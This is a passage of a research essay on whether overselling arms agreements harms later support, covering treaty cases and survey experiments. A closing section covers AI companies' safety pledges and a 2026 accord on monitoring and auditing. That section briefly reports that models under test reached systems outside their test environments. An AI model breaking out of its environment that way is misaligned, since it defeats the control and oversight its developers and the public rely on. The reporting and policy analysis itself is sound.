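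Resentment over disarmament persisted in 2026. Flatoff and Kimball say the five recognised nuclear powers worked together to remove specific commitments from the draft. The draft also lost the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely does not entitle them to keep their weapons indefinitely. Ireland, speaking for six governments, said they had expected more flexibility from the nuclear powers. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) blames both the war with Iran and the nuclear powers' resistance. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told the nuclear powers that it was "simply wrong" to assume other countries would keep their side of the bargain regardless. Her warning concerned their conduct since 1968, and that conduct explains the resentment much better than anything Johnson said.

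### The INF Treaty

Ronald Reagan hardly needed to exaggerate the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. When he and Mikhail Gorbachev signed it in December 1987, he said it would eliminate an entire class of American and Soviet missiles, and the text did require this for land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Arms Control in the Cold War* lists the main ones as the Pershings and cruise missiles that the United States had recently deployed in Europe, and the Soviet SS-20s. The two countries had destroyed almost 2,700 missiles by 1991.

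Reagan also repeated a Russian proverb, "trust, but verify", so often that Gorbachev teased him about it. The phrase reminded listeners that the other side might cheat, and the treaty let each country send inspectors to the other's missile sites. But listeners could not have known from the phrase that the inspections would last only 13 years, ending in 2001.

A few years later, Russian leaders began to object to giving up missiles that China, Pakistan and Iran were free to build, according to CSBA's *Arms Control: Can Its Future Be Found in Its Past?* (2021) by Eric Edelman, a former senior Pentagon official. Moscow and Washington proposed extending the treaty to other countries, but none would join. Around 2008, Edelman writes, Russia apparently decided to develop weapons with the banned ranges. Two American administrations spent more than five years trying to bring Russia back into compliance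 before the United States withdrew in August 2019.

Edelman defends the withdrawal by arguing that it made no sense to stay in a treaty limiting two countries when only one was obeying it. His objection is to cheating, and it does not depend on Reagan's speech. The treaty's collapse also did not stop the United States and Russia from extending New START for five years in early 2021. Mitch McConnell, the Republican leader in the Senate, complained that Joe Biden had given Russia the extension "for free", but he was objecting to how Biden bargained rather than to treaties in general.

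New START then expired in February 2026 with nothing to replace it. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, blames Russia's war in Ukraine and American worries about China's growing arsenal. The 1987 announcement was accurate, but that could not protect arms control from either problem.

### Syria's chemical weapons

In August 2013 a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. Barack Obama, who had called the use of chemical weapons a "red line", was preparing air strikes when Russia proposed that Syria surrender its arsenal instead. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. An international mission removed the last of them from the country in June 2014.

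Whether officials oversold the Syria deal depends largely on whether they said "declared" when describing the stockpile. In July 2014 Secretary of State John Kerry said on television that the deal had got "100 percent" of the chemical weapons out. In August Obama announced the elimination of Syria's "declared" stockpile, but in January 2017 the national security adviser, Susan Rice, said that Syria had verifiably given up its stockpile. Inspectors could confirm the destruction only of what Syria had told them about, and by mid-2014 they were already questioning gaps in its declaration. Kerry's claim, unlike Obama's, would be false if Syria had hidden some weapons.

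On 4 April 2017 another sarin attack killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun. International investigators blamed the Syrian government, which denied it. The fact-checking site PolitiFact withdrew its "Mostly True" rating of Kerry's claim. Donald Trump blamed Obama for failing to enforce the red line and ordered a strike with 59 cruise missiles.

Washington Post–ABC News polls suggest that party loyalty mattered far more than Kerry's claim. In 2013, 22 per cent of Republicans supported the strikes Obama was considering. In 2017, 86 per cent supported the one Trump had carried out. Support among Democrats barely moved, from 38 to 37 per cent. If Kerry's claim had caused the change, opinion should have moved most among Democrats, who were the most likely to have believed him. However, the polls covered military action rather than agreements, so they can't show whether people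 trusted the next deal less.

### The Iran nuclear deal

In July 2015, Iran agreed with six world powers to limit its uranium enrichment and admit more inspectors in return for relief from sanctions. Obama said that "every pathway to a nuclear weapon is cut off" and that the deal rested on verification rather than trust. But some of the main limits lasted only 10 or 15 years. He had acknowledged this in an interview that April, saying that after about 13 years Iran might need almost no time to produce enough material for a bomb. His claim about pathways went too far, although a careful listener could have learned from the interview that the limits were temporary.

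The campaign to sell the deal also caused a dispute. In May 2016 a New York Times Magazine profile of Ben Rhodes, an Obama adviser, quoted him describing an "echo chamber" of outside experts who repeated the administration's case. It also argued that the White House had misled the public by suggesting that serious talks began only after Iran elected a more moderate president in 2013, although secret contacts had started earlier. Rhodes denied misleading anyone. Critics treated the article as proof of overselling, but by then Congress had already reviewed the deal.

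American opinion turned against the Iran nuclear deal before the deal had any results that could disappoint people. Pew Research Center found that approval fell from 33 per cent in July 2015 to 21 per cent in September, and Iran did not complete its first steps until January 2016. In the September poll, 42 per cent of Democrats and 6 per cent of Republicans approved. That same month every Republican senator opposed the deal, and it survived only because enough Democrats blocked the vote of disapproval. The pattern resembles the debate over SALT II, when support fell as people heard more from the treaty's opponents.

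Trump withdrew from the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018, while international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping to its limits. In a CNN poll that month, 63 per cent of Americans wanted to stay in. CNN's question differed from Pew's, and people may prefer to keep a deal they would not have signed. Still, neither Iranian cheating nor public disillusionment drove the American exit, and partisanship explains it better.

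The pattern was different in Iran, where President Hassan Rouhani had presented the deal as a way out of the country's economic troubles. In University of Maryland surveys, approval among Iranians fell from about 76 per cent in August 2015 to about 55 per cent in January 2018, and large majorities said that ordinary people's living conditions had not improved. The United States had not yet left the deal, so its formal collapse cannot explain this early decline. By October 2019, after American sanctions had returned, approval was down to 42 per cent.

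Of the six cases, this one comes closest to the sequence the disillusionment hypothesis predicts, but the surveys don't establish its last two steps. Iranians could have blamed either Rouhani for exaggerating or Washington for discouraging foreign banks, and disappointment with this deal may not have carried over to later ones. People in an authoritarian state may also be careful about what they tell pollsters.

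By late 2026 little of the deal remained. Iran began exceeding the deal's limits in 2019. The United States and Israel attacked Iran in June 2025, and Britain, France and Germany brought back UN sanctions that September. The United States and Israel attacked again from 28 February 2026, but Perry World House judges that their attempts to destroy Iran's nuclear facilities and force it to negotiate away the programme have not succeeded so far.

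### The Singapore summit

Trump's June 2018 claim that there was "no longer a Nuclear Threat" from North Korea went further beyond the evidence than any other in this group. His next summit with Kim Jong Un, in Hanoi in February 2019, ended without a deal. North Korea resumed testing missiles that May and was still developing new nuclear-capable ones in 2026.

Few Americans seem to have believed Trump. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken just after the summit, about a quarter expected the two countries to keep their commitments. People may have been sceptical because of earlier failures. Edelman notes that many had thought a 1994 agreement had eased, if not solved, the problem of North Korea's nuclear programme. People who expected little from the Singapore summit could not have been badly disappointed by how little it achieved.

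Americans may still have become less worried about North Korea. Each February, Gallup asks them to name their country's greatest enemy. North Korea's share fell from 51 per cent in 2018 to 14 per cent in 2019, although it still had its nuclear weapons. What Trump wrote may have lulled people, but North Korea had also stopped testing long-range missiles and the two leaders had stopped threatening each other, which gave people a reason to worry less regardless of what he wrote. The question also allows only one answer, so growing concern about Russia or China would lower North Korea's share.

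### Claim, outcome or party?

The grid compares these cases and adds the 1963 test ban and the 1972 SALT agreements. A claim counts as strong if senior officials said that a danger had ended or greatly fallen, or that relations had been transformed, without giving similar prominence to the agreement's limitations. An agreement counts as having held if the parties mostly kept its main terms for at least ten years.

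| | Held for ten years or more | Failed sooner |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong claims** | Non-Proliferation Treaty; SALT (mainly the ABM Treaty) | Kellogg–Briand Pact; Syria; Iran; Singapore |
| **Cautious claims** | 1963 test ban; INF Treaty | None |

The grid gives the critics only weak support. Four of the six agreements with strong claims failed, and both of those with cautious claims held. But if claims had nothing to do with success, the chance that both cautious cases would be among the four that held is 6 in 28, or about 21 per cent.

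Weak agreements could also lead to overselling, rather than the reverse. Reagan could describe the INF Treaty accurately and still impress people because it required so much. An accurate description of the Singapore statement would have impressed few people. If leaders exaggerate most when an agreement is weak, strong claims will often precede failure even if the claims do no harm.

The biggest problem is the empty cell for agreements that failed after cautious claims, because it leaves nothing to compare with the four that failed after strong claims. Two cases could arguably fill it. The INF Treaty had failed by 2019, and its end brought anger at Russia but no visible public backlash against arms control. Defenders of the Iran deal would call Obama's claims cautious, because he stressed verification and admitted that the limits would expire. If they are right, a cautiously announced agreement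 met far stronger domestic opposition than the Singapore statement did.

Outcomes therefore explain most of the reaction to the Kellogg–Briand Pact, the NPT and the INF Treaty. Partisanship explains more of the American reaction to the Syrian and Iranian deals. The Singapore agreement drew little backlash. The best candidate for harm from overselling is Iranian opinion between 2015 and 2018, after Rouhani, rather than an American president, had raised hopes for the deal.

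### What six chosen cases can show

These six cases are enough to disprove the rule that overselling always ruins an agreement, because Johnson oversold the NPT and it lasted. Accuracy does not guarantee survival either, since the INF Treaty collapsed even though Reagan had described it accurately. Disappointment with one agreement can also lead to demands for a stronger one, as it did among the governments that voted for the 2017 ban.

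The cases cannot show how often overselling causes harm, or how much. They are famous agreements, nearly all announced by American presidents, and their audiences ranged from senators to Iranians polled by telephone. The polls asked different questions, and some placements are debatable. For example, if an agreement counts as having held only if it is still in force, the INF Treaty and the SALT agreements both change columns.

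The most useful addition to this comparison would be an agreement that officials made modest claims about and that failed within a few years. Such agreements probably exist, but they are hard to find because journalists and political opponents have less reason to write about a failure when the government promised little.

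## Experiments on promises, expectations and trust

Researchers can use experiments to compare how people react to the same disappointing result after modest or exaggerated claims, a comparison missing from the historical cases. They randomly assign people to read different versions of an announcement, give everyone the same bad news and compare the reactions. Because the assignment is random, a difference too large to be a fluke should come from the wording.

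Most of the relevant experiments concern vaccines, official statistics or threats of war rather than arms control. Each tests only one or two steps of the disillusionment hypothesis, which holds that an exaggerated claim raises expectations, the agreement visibly falls short of them, people blame the claim, and support for the next agreement drops.

### When leaders set high expectations

In *Expectation setting and retrospective voting*, Malhotra and Margalit (2014) report experiments that varied a leader's prediction and the eventual outcome separately, then measured public support for the leader. These experiments bear on the fourth link, blame, because they show how people react to the same poor outcome after a high prediction and after a low one.

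Leaders who set high expectations and missed them lost support if they had directly influenced the outcome, or if they had only limited influence but the prediction revealed something about their judgement. When neither condition applied, high expectations helped the leader. Malhotra and Margalit take this to mean that voters value optimism as a personal trait.

An announcement of an arms agreement usually involves all these situations. A president controls whether his own government carries out the terms, so he should lose support if he breaks a promise to do so. He has much less influence over the other side, but his prediction that it will comply shows how well he understands it. Henry Kissinger predicted in 1972 that the Soviet Union would not risk circumventing the SALT agreements.

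It is harder to tell how people interpret the broadest claims. When Donald Trump announced that North Korea was no longer a nuclear threat, some voters may have heard a judgement about Kim Jong Un, which they could later hold against Trump. Others may have thought he was only expressing good cheer. If most people interpret sweeping claims about peace in this second way, leaders risk little personally by making them, even though these claims go furthest beyond the evidence.

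The experiments measured support for the leader, and a voter who punishes a president for a failed prediction may still support the next treaty.

### The same bad news after different claims

Stedtnitz, Szewach and Johns, in *Public reactions to communication of uncertainty*, came closer to testing the full sequence. On 22 December 2020 they surveyed 2,165 people in the UK and asked most of them to imagine a COVID-19 vaccine with particular test results. One group read that the vaccine reduced transmission by 90 per cent. A second group read the same figure with a range of 83 to 97 per cent, and a third group also read why nobody could be exact. Participants then imagined that, a few months later, the manufacturer had revised the figure to 83 per cent.

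Three more groups read about safety. They saw an estimate that 2 in 10,000 people would have serious side effects, either alone or with a range of 1 to 6, and later learned that the true figure was 6 in 10,000.

The single figure was a mildly oversold claim, because it was more precise than the evidence allowed. The people who saw it were much more likely to feel let down.

| Share who said the vaccine was worse than they had expected | Figure only | Figure and range | Figure, range and explanation |
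|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | 84% | 61% | 57% |
| Safety | 52% | 40% | 38% |

The first two columns differ by 23 percentage points for effectiveness and 12 for safety. A rough calculation from the group sizes gives 95 per cent confidence intervals of about 16 to 30 points and 3 to 21 points, respectively. This is good evidence for the second and third links, that the original claim changed what people expected and therefore whether they saw a shortfall.

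The evidence for the fourth link is weaker. After the bad news about effectiveness, people who had seen a range were significantly more willing to be vaccinated than people who had seen only the figure. The difference was similar in the safety groups but just missed statistical significance. But people who had seen a range mostly did not rate the vaccine as safer or more effective than the others did. The loss that overselling worsened was also small, because the bad news lowered average willingness by only 0.14 points on a seven-point scale.

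Giving the ranges in advance did not reduce willingness to be vaccinated. The only significant drop was 0.16 points in perceived safety, among people who also read the explanation. This is evidence against the underselling hypothesis, at least when caution means adding a range to an attractive figure.

The updated figures fell exactly on the edge of the range, which made this an easy test of the cautious version. Arms agreements can fail far outside any range an official would have offered. For example, a government that expected a treaty partner to destroy between 83 and 97 per cent of its banned missiles might learn that the partner had secretly built new ones. Stedtnitz and colleagues did not test bad news of that kind or ask whether people still trusted the manufacturer.

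### Punishment for breaking a commitment

Supporters of strong claims argue that public promises bind leaders because voters will punish those who break them. *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz, 2007) provided the first direct evidence of this kind of punishment, known as audience costs. It used survey experiments to measure how people react when a leader threatens another country and then backs down. Leaders who backed down lost support at home under a wide range of conditions, and they lost more the further they had escalated.

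This is also relevant to the fourth link, since it suggests that a leader who commits himself more deeply loses more by backing down. But escalation in a crisis can include moving troops as well as making bolder statements, so the finding doesn't show that bolder statements alone would increase the loss.

The leaders in these experiments also broke their own commitments, but many arms agreements fail because the other side cheats. A voter who would punish a president for an empty threat has no obvious reason to punish one whose treaty partner secretly built banned missiles, unless the president had vouched for that partner.

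Another difficulty is that breaking a commitment may be the more popular choice. In *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, Trager points out that Tomz did not compare how much support a leader loses by backing down with how much he loses by going to war. The article reports two large experiments on representative samples that measured presidential approval after every outcome of a crisis, including war. Arms agreements require the same comparison. If the other side starts cheating, a president who promised to respect the limits may lose support by leaving the agreement but may lose more by staying.

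Arms control also depends more on promises of restraint than on threats. *Commitment and Consistency in Audience Costs Theory* argues that if voters punish inconsistency, they should punish a leader who breaks a promise to stay out of a conflict, as well as one who makes an empty threat. If so, the same logic applies to a government that breaks a promise not to build a weapon. Voters might care less about consistency if keeping the promise would have weakened their own country.

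### The price of admitting drawbacks

An official who describes an agreement candidly may lose support for it now but be trusted more later. *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines* (Petersen, Bor and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar trade-off for vaccines, based on experiments with more than 13,000 people, half Danish and half American.

Researchers compared vague descriptions of a vaccine with specific ones that disclosed either good or bad features. According to Stedtnitz and colleagues, a vague message might call the vaccine "sufficiently effective", while a candid one might admit that it was less safe or less effective than a flu vaccine. Admitting drawbacks reduced willingness to accept the vaccine but increased trust in health authorities. The vague messages did not increase acceptance, and they lowered trust and led more people to endorse conspiracy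 theories.

A negotiator with an imperfect treaty faces a choice similar to that of a health official with an imperfect vaccine. Each needs people to accept something useful but flawed, and to believe the authorities about the next treaty or vaccine. Most of the senators or members of the public they address cannot check the claims themselves. The experiments on threats of war do not involve this choice because nobody has to approve anything before the leader acts.

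The comparison has an important flaw, because losing only a few supporters can defeat a treaty. If candour puts off 3 per cent of the people who would have been vaccinated, the other 97 per cent still get the vaccine. But if 68 senators would vote for an oversold treaty when all 100 vote, and candour puts off two of them, the treaty fails and nobody gets its benefits. John F. Kennedy, however, won approval for the test ban with 14 votes to spare, so he could have lost some support through candour and still won.

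A rough calculation shows that the net effect of overselling depends on how much a disappointment hurts later treaties and how many it hurts. Suppose overselling raises a treaty's chance of ratification from 60 to 70 per cent, half of all ratified treaties disappoint, and each disappointment after overselling lowers the next treaty's chance by *d* percentage points. Overselling then raises the first treaty's chance by 10 points and lowers the second's by 0.7 × 0.5 × *d*, or 0.35*d*, on average. These are equal when *d* is about 29 points, so overselling produces more ratified treaties if *d* is lower. If the disappointment hurts the next three treaties equally, the break-even point falls to less than 10 points.

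Petersen and colleagues' results suggest that candour affects both acceptance and trust, but they don't show how large *d* is. The researchers compared candour with vagueness, and a specific exaggeration might win more support than a vague reassurance. Stedtnitz and colleagues describe another experiment in which a message calling a vaccine "100% effective" against severe illness led to more acceptance than an uncertain message without numbers. The difference could have come from the confidence of the first message or the vagueness of the second.

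### Stating uncertainty

Admitting a known flaw is different from admitting that an estimate may be wrong. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments with 4,249 people in total. In the first, 1,122 participants read a figure about UK unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only the figure, some also saw a numerical range, and others also read that it "could be somewhat higher or lower".

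Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, repeated the comparison with 10,519 people in 12 countries. Participants read that about 17 per cent of people aged 70 to 80 who caught COVID-19 needed hospital care, with a range of 10 to 34 per cent.

| Change in trust, compared with the figure alone (95% confidence interval) | Trust in the number | Trust in its source |
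|---|---|---|
| Van der Bles and colleagues, range | −0.21 (−0.43 to 0.01) | 0.03 (−0.18 to 0.24) |
| Van der Bles and colleagues, words | −1.01 (−1.23 to −0.79) | −0.36 (−0.57 to −0.15) |
| Kerr and colleagues, range | −0.15 (−0.24 to −0.05) | −0.06 (−0.12 to 0.01) |
| Kerr and colleagues, words | −0.26 (−0.34 to −0.19) | −0.12 (−0.19 to −0.06) |

All changes are measured in points on seven-point scales. Giving a range barely reduced trust in the number and had no clear effect on trust in the people who produced it. A vague warning reduced trust more, though the drop was much smaller in the larger study.

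Van der Bles and colleagues also tested the effect of giving a numerical range outside the laboratory. In October 2019, visitors to the BBC News website saw one of three versions of an article on unemployment, and 1,531 of them answered questions about it. Those who read that the rate was 3.9 per cent, "between 3.7% and 4.1%", rated the figure 0.25 points less certain (95 per cent confidence interval 0.06 to 0.44) than those who saw no range, but trusted the figure and the statisticians just as much.

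In the BBC test and two of the online experiments, small hedges such as "estimated" or "around" did not make people see the figure as significantly more uncertain. If "can" in Kennedy's list of the test ban's benefits worked the same way, many viewers may have heard the benefits as promises. But the experiments tested hedges attached to statistics, and Kennedy's blunter warnings were much harder to miss.

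Claims about an agreement are mostly forecasts, and Kerr and colleagues tested a forecast in a second study. They showed 2,309 people in the UK an estimate of daily COVID-19 deaths for either the past week or the coming one. Adding a wide range (371 to 1,081) to the forecast of 591 deaths did not significantly reduce trust in the number or its source. But Kerr and colleagues cite an experiment by other researchers in which people who saw future deaths as a range trusted scientists less than people who saw a single number.

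Stating uncertainty did not increase trust in either of Kerr and colleagues' studies, but Petersen and colleagues found that admitting drawbacks did. Perhaps people trust a speaker more when he volunteers something that hurts his own case, which an error range doesn't clearly do. If so, telling senators that inspectors cannot enter military bases would earn more trust than telling them that inspectors will detect 60 to 80 per cent of violations.

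Averages also hide disagreement among listeners. Van der Bles and colleagues' earlier review, *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (2019), reports that in several studies between 25 and 49 per cent of participants took ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while between 8 and 20 per cent took them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence.

Negotiators may lose more trust than statisticians do when they admit uncertainty, for two reasons. They can rarely give an honest numerical range for how far the danger of war has fallen, so they have to express the uncertainty in words, which reduces trust more than numbers do. And according to the research that Stedtnitz and colleagues review, people react worst when the uncertainty comes from disagreement among experts. Arms-control hearings make such disagreement public. In 1963 Edward Teller opposed the test ban while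 the Joint Chiefs of Staff supported it, and Kennedy could not have hidden that dispute by sounding more certain.

An official can also express too much doubt. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, changed how it communicated about vaccines. The University of Copenhagen's *Uncertainty-based communication fuels vaccine scepticism* (2026) describes how the new message, tested by an international team, affected people's views of vaccines and the authorities. According to the life-science network LISAvienna, the message reduced participants' trust in the CDC and increased their support for typical strategies of science denial, such as quoting studies selectively. The researchers recommend keeping such changes closely aligned with the evidence. The same standard applies to a treaty, since a government that exaggerates the chance of cheating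 also misleads people.

### Why senators may ignore the president's claims

Senators can believe or doubt a president for reasons unrelated to his choice of words. *The Ratification Premium* (Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, 2018) uses a mathematical model and historical cases, rather than an experiment, to explain why hawkish presidents win approval for arms control more easily.

In the model, a politician values a given level of military spending at

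(1 − *m*) + *g* × *m* / (*m* + *f*),

where *m* is the share of its resources that the country spends on its military, *f* is the adversary's share, and *g* is how much the politician cares about prevailing abroad compared with consumption at home. Hawks have a high *g* and doves a low one. The president knows whether the adversary will comply with a treaty, but most senators do not.

For example, suppose both countries spend 25 per cent and a treaty requires both to cut to 20 per cent. A dove with a *g* of 0.64 and a hawk with a *g* of 2 would value the possible outcomes as follows.

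| | No treaty | Both countries cut | The adversary cheats and only the home country cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dove | 1.07 | 1.12 | 1.08 |
| Hawk | 1.75 | 1.80 | 1.69 |

The hawk gains from the treaty only if the adversary complies, so senators can infer from his support that he expects compliance. The dove gains slightly even if the adversary cheats, because he wanted to spend less on the military anyway. Senators therefore cannot judge from his support whether the treaty is safe.

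A dovish president can get around this by winning over a hawkish senator who specialises in defence and knows as much as he does. He usually does so by agreeing to more military spending in areas the treaty does not cover. Other senators may know about the deal and still trust the endorsement, as long as the specialist is hawkish enough. Kreps and colleagues call the extra concession doves make a "ratification premium".

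They compare Richard Nixon's SALT agreements with Jimmy Carter's SALT II, and George W. Bush's 2002 treaty on strategic weapons with Barack Obama's New START. Both Republicans won approval easily. Carter came close to a deal to raise defence spending in exchange for ratification, but a series of crises made the required concessions too great. Obama won approval by agreeing to a major modernisation of nuclear weapons. The comparison covers only two pairs of treaties and deliberately excludes the concessions presidents make to win over the Joint Chiefs of Staff, which Nixon also had to make.

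If senators reason as the model assumes, overselling may fail at the second link. They will discount even extravagant praise from a dovish president for his treaty, because he would praise it whether it was good or bad, so they will not form inflated expectations that later events could disappoint. Under the model, Carter's difficulties over SALT II may also have come less from his officials' modest presentation than from senators' suspicion that he would have accepted an unsafe treaty, which a grander speech would not have removed.

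Voters may not hear the claims. Kreps and colleagues cite a Pew survey from December 2010, shortly before the Senate voted on New START. Most Americans supported the treaty, but 52 per cent had heard only a little about it and 31 per cent had heard nothing, so most Americans can't have formed strong expectations from Obama's speeches. An experiment shows the claim to every participant, so it probably exaggerates how much an announcement affects the public.

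### From one disappointment to the next decision

The last link, lower support for a different agreement, has the least evidence. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports a survey of 763 people hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines. Almost 35 per cent said that what scientists and politicians had told them about COVID-19 had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general. Critics of overselling fear that scepticism could spread in the same way from one treaty to all treaties.

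The researchers asked this sceptical group for reasons. About 91 per cent blamed communication they could not understand, and about 61 per cent felt that important information, such as harms and uncertainties, was missing. The second complaint is closer to overselling, but it came from only about a fifth of everyone surveyed. People are also poor judges of what changed their minds. Someone who already distrusted vaccines might blame the government's messages because that seems a more respectable reason. The survey had no comparison group that had heard franker messages, so it can't show that frankness would have prevented the scepticism.

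### Limits of the experiments

Participants in many of these experiments judged invented situations in which they had nothing to lose. Someone who says in a survey that he would support a president, or take an imaginary vaccine, may act differently when the crisis or the vaccine is real. Stedtnitz and colleagues also had an unusually willing sample. More than half of the participants had degrees, and British parties were united behind vaccination at the time.

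Another problem is that the vaccine experiment left little time between promise and disappointment. Participants learned the bad news after answering some questions about themselves, while the original claim was still fresh. SALT II reached the Senate seven years after Nixon's speech to Congress. By then many people would have forgotten what he had claimed, and reminders from the treaty's opponents may have mattered more than anyone's memory of the speech. An experiment that lasts a few minutes doesn't test the effects of forgetting or of such reminders.

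Party loyalty could overwhelm the effects that researchers have measured. Changes of a few tenths of a point on a seven-point scale look small beside the swing in Republican support for air strikes on Syria after the presidency changed parties. In van der Bles and colleagues' fourth experiment, people with favourable and unfavourable views of immigration reacted in the same way to uncertainty about migration figures. This is encouraging, but the article did not link the figures to a party leader.

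None of these experiments follows the same people from one oversold agreement to the next. A direct test would give one randomly chosen group an exaggerated account of an arms agreement and another group an accurate one, then tell both that the agreement had failed in the same way. Several months later, researchers would ask both groups about a different agreement negotiated by a different president. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in support from 50 to 45 per cent, they would need about 1,600 people in each group to finish the study. If half the participants dropped out, they would have to start with about 6,400, less than half the number in Petersen and colleagues' experiments.

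## What AI companies promised on safety and what they kept

AI companies have been making public safety promises to governments since 2023, and some are now old enough to assess. In one respect, these promises are a cleaner test of overselling than arms treaties. A company decides for itself whether to test a model, hire an auditor or let outsiders read its files, so it can't blame a broken promise on someone else, as a president can when a treaty partner cheats.

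### The 2023 White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to Joe Biden's White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised to have testers attack their models in search of dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), share information about risks, and reward outsiders who reported flaws. They also promised to guard unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief who copied them could run the model. The other four commitments were to mark AI-generated sound and images, report what models can and cannot do, research risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change.

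The White House called the commitments "a critical step toward developing responsible AI" and said the companies had chosen to undertake them "immediately". But the July text covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so the promised testing did not apply to products people were already using. In September the White House changed the threshold to models more powerful than the signing company's own best model, so the commitments also covered new models from companies behind the leaders.

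Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, each based on a phrase from the text, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. A company scored a point if its own publications up to 31 December 2024 contained enough evidence that it had done what the phrase described. Two researchers separately scored every company on every question. They agreed on about three-quarters of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest.

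The average score was about 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, and Apple came last with 13. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 per cent, against 45 per cent for the eight that signed in September. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments fitted the first group's existing business better. If so, some of the higher scores reflect what companies would have done anyway. For example, all 16 reported their models' capabilities, which also helps them advertise their models.

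Companies scored lowest on the security of model weights, where 11 of the 16 got zero. The abstract gives an average of 17 per cent, but the results section gives 22.9 per cent. The lower figure fits the other results. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three requirements, and the other two companies with any points can have met only one each. That makes 8 points out of a possible 48, or about 17 per cent.

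These scores can understate compliance because they depend on public evidence, and only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. A company that guarded its weights well but kept quiet about it would have scored zero for doing so, though secrecy about security may be sensible. The scores can also overstate compliance. Most companies got full credit for marking AI-generated sound and images, in many cases because they did not make models that produce either. Some promises were too vague to break, such as the one to "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams". The text gives no details of what that would involve, and the researchers found enough evidence of it at only two companies, Google and Inflection.

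By the end of 2024, the public could probably confirm that the companies had kept about half of their promises. Wang and colleagues blame the design of the commitments, which came with no way to monitor them. They also cite a 2024 article for which MIT Technology Review asked the first seven signatories what they had done. The magazine found more progress on red-teaming and watermarking than on information sharing and public reporting.

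Without monitoring, companies were free to describe the result generously. OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework*, a proposal for national regulation, counts the commitments as existing safeguards because frontier developers have "already adopted" them. "Adopted" here means that the companies signed the commitments, but a reader could easily take it to mean that they had carried them out.

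### Seoul and the pledge to pause

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which covered fewer topics than the White House list but were more demanding. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. The British government, which hosted the summit with South Korea, called the agreement a historic first.

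Anyone can check whether a company published a framework by the deadline. The promise to hold back a dangerous model is much harder to check, because each company sets its own thresholds and usually tests its own models against them. A company could keep this promise by setting its thresholds so high that its models don't reach them.

A company can also change its framework. In February 2026 Anthropic revised its safety policy and dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It needed nobody else's consent, because it had made the pledge by itself. Pausing alone is also expensive for a company, since its competitors can continue.

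A withdrawn pledge is hard to classify as kept or broken. A company that drops a promise before having to act on it has not broken the promise, but people who relied on it lose the same protection as if the company had. Withdrawing a pledge openly is at least more honest than leaving it in place and ignoring it. But the company oversold the policy if it knew at the time of the announcement that it would pause only when its rivals did.

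### The wording of the White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Donald Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI. In a poll cited in Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), 9 per cent of respondents favoured it.) The text fits on one page and describes four layers of protection:

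1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including whether it hacks into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and problems get fixed.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that checks the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from both and makes sure the company acts on them.

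Real incidents supported the concern about hacking. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all recently disclosed that models under test had reached systems outside their test environments.

The verbs determine how much the companies promised.

| Words in the accord | What they apply to | What would break the promise |
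|---|---|---|
| "we believe each company should implement" | The four layers | Very little, since a company with no auditor can still believe that it should have one |
| "will meet regularly" | Joint work on safety standards and best practices | Failing to meet |
| "may make sense to codify" | Turning the four layers into law | Nothing |

Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* makes this criticism. Its writer worked at the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which negotiates binding security agreements with companies. By law those agreements must be effective, verifiable and enforceable. The writer says any government lawyer would replace "believe" and "should" with "will" or "shall".

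This reading may be slightly too harsh. The accord's subtitle calls it a "Joint Commitment", and according to Mascellino, the signatories committed to the measures whether or not they ever become law. A company that ignored the four layers would be breaking a commitment, but it could always say it was still working on them, because the text set no deadline.

The National Law Review notes that the accord also doesn't set qualifications for auditors, define independence, prescribe tests or require companies to publish the results. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that two companies could satisfy it with audits of very different quality. An auditor might also assess controls it had helped to design. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and would profit from stricter rules, but the accord's text does leave these points open.

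Wang and colleagues had recommended that future commitments be precise, suit each company's business and let the public check them, for example through a report after six months. The accord follows none of these recommendations and is less detailed than the 2023 commitments. Its main addition is the outside auditor.

### What Trump claimed for it

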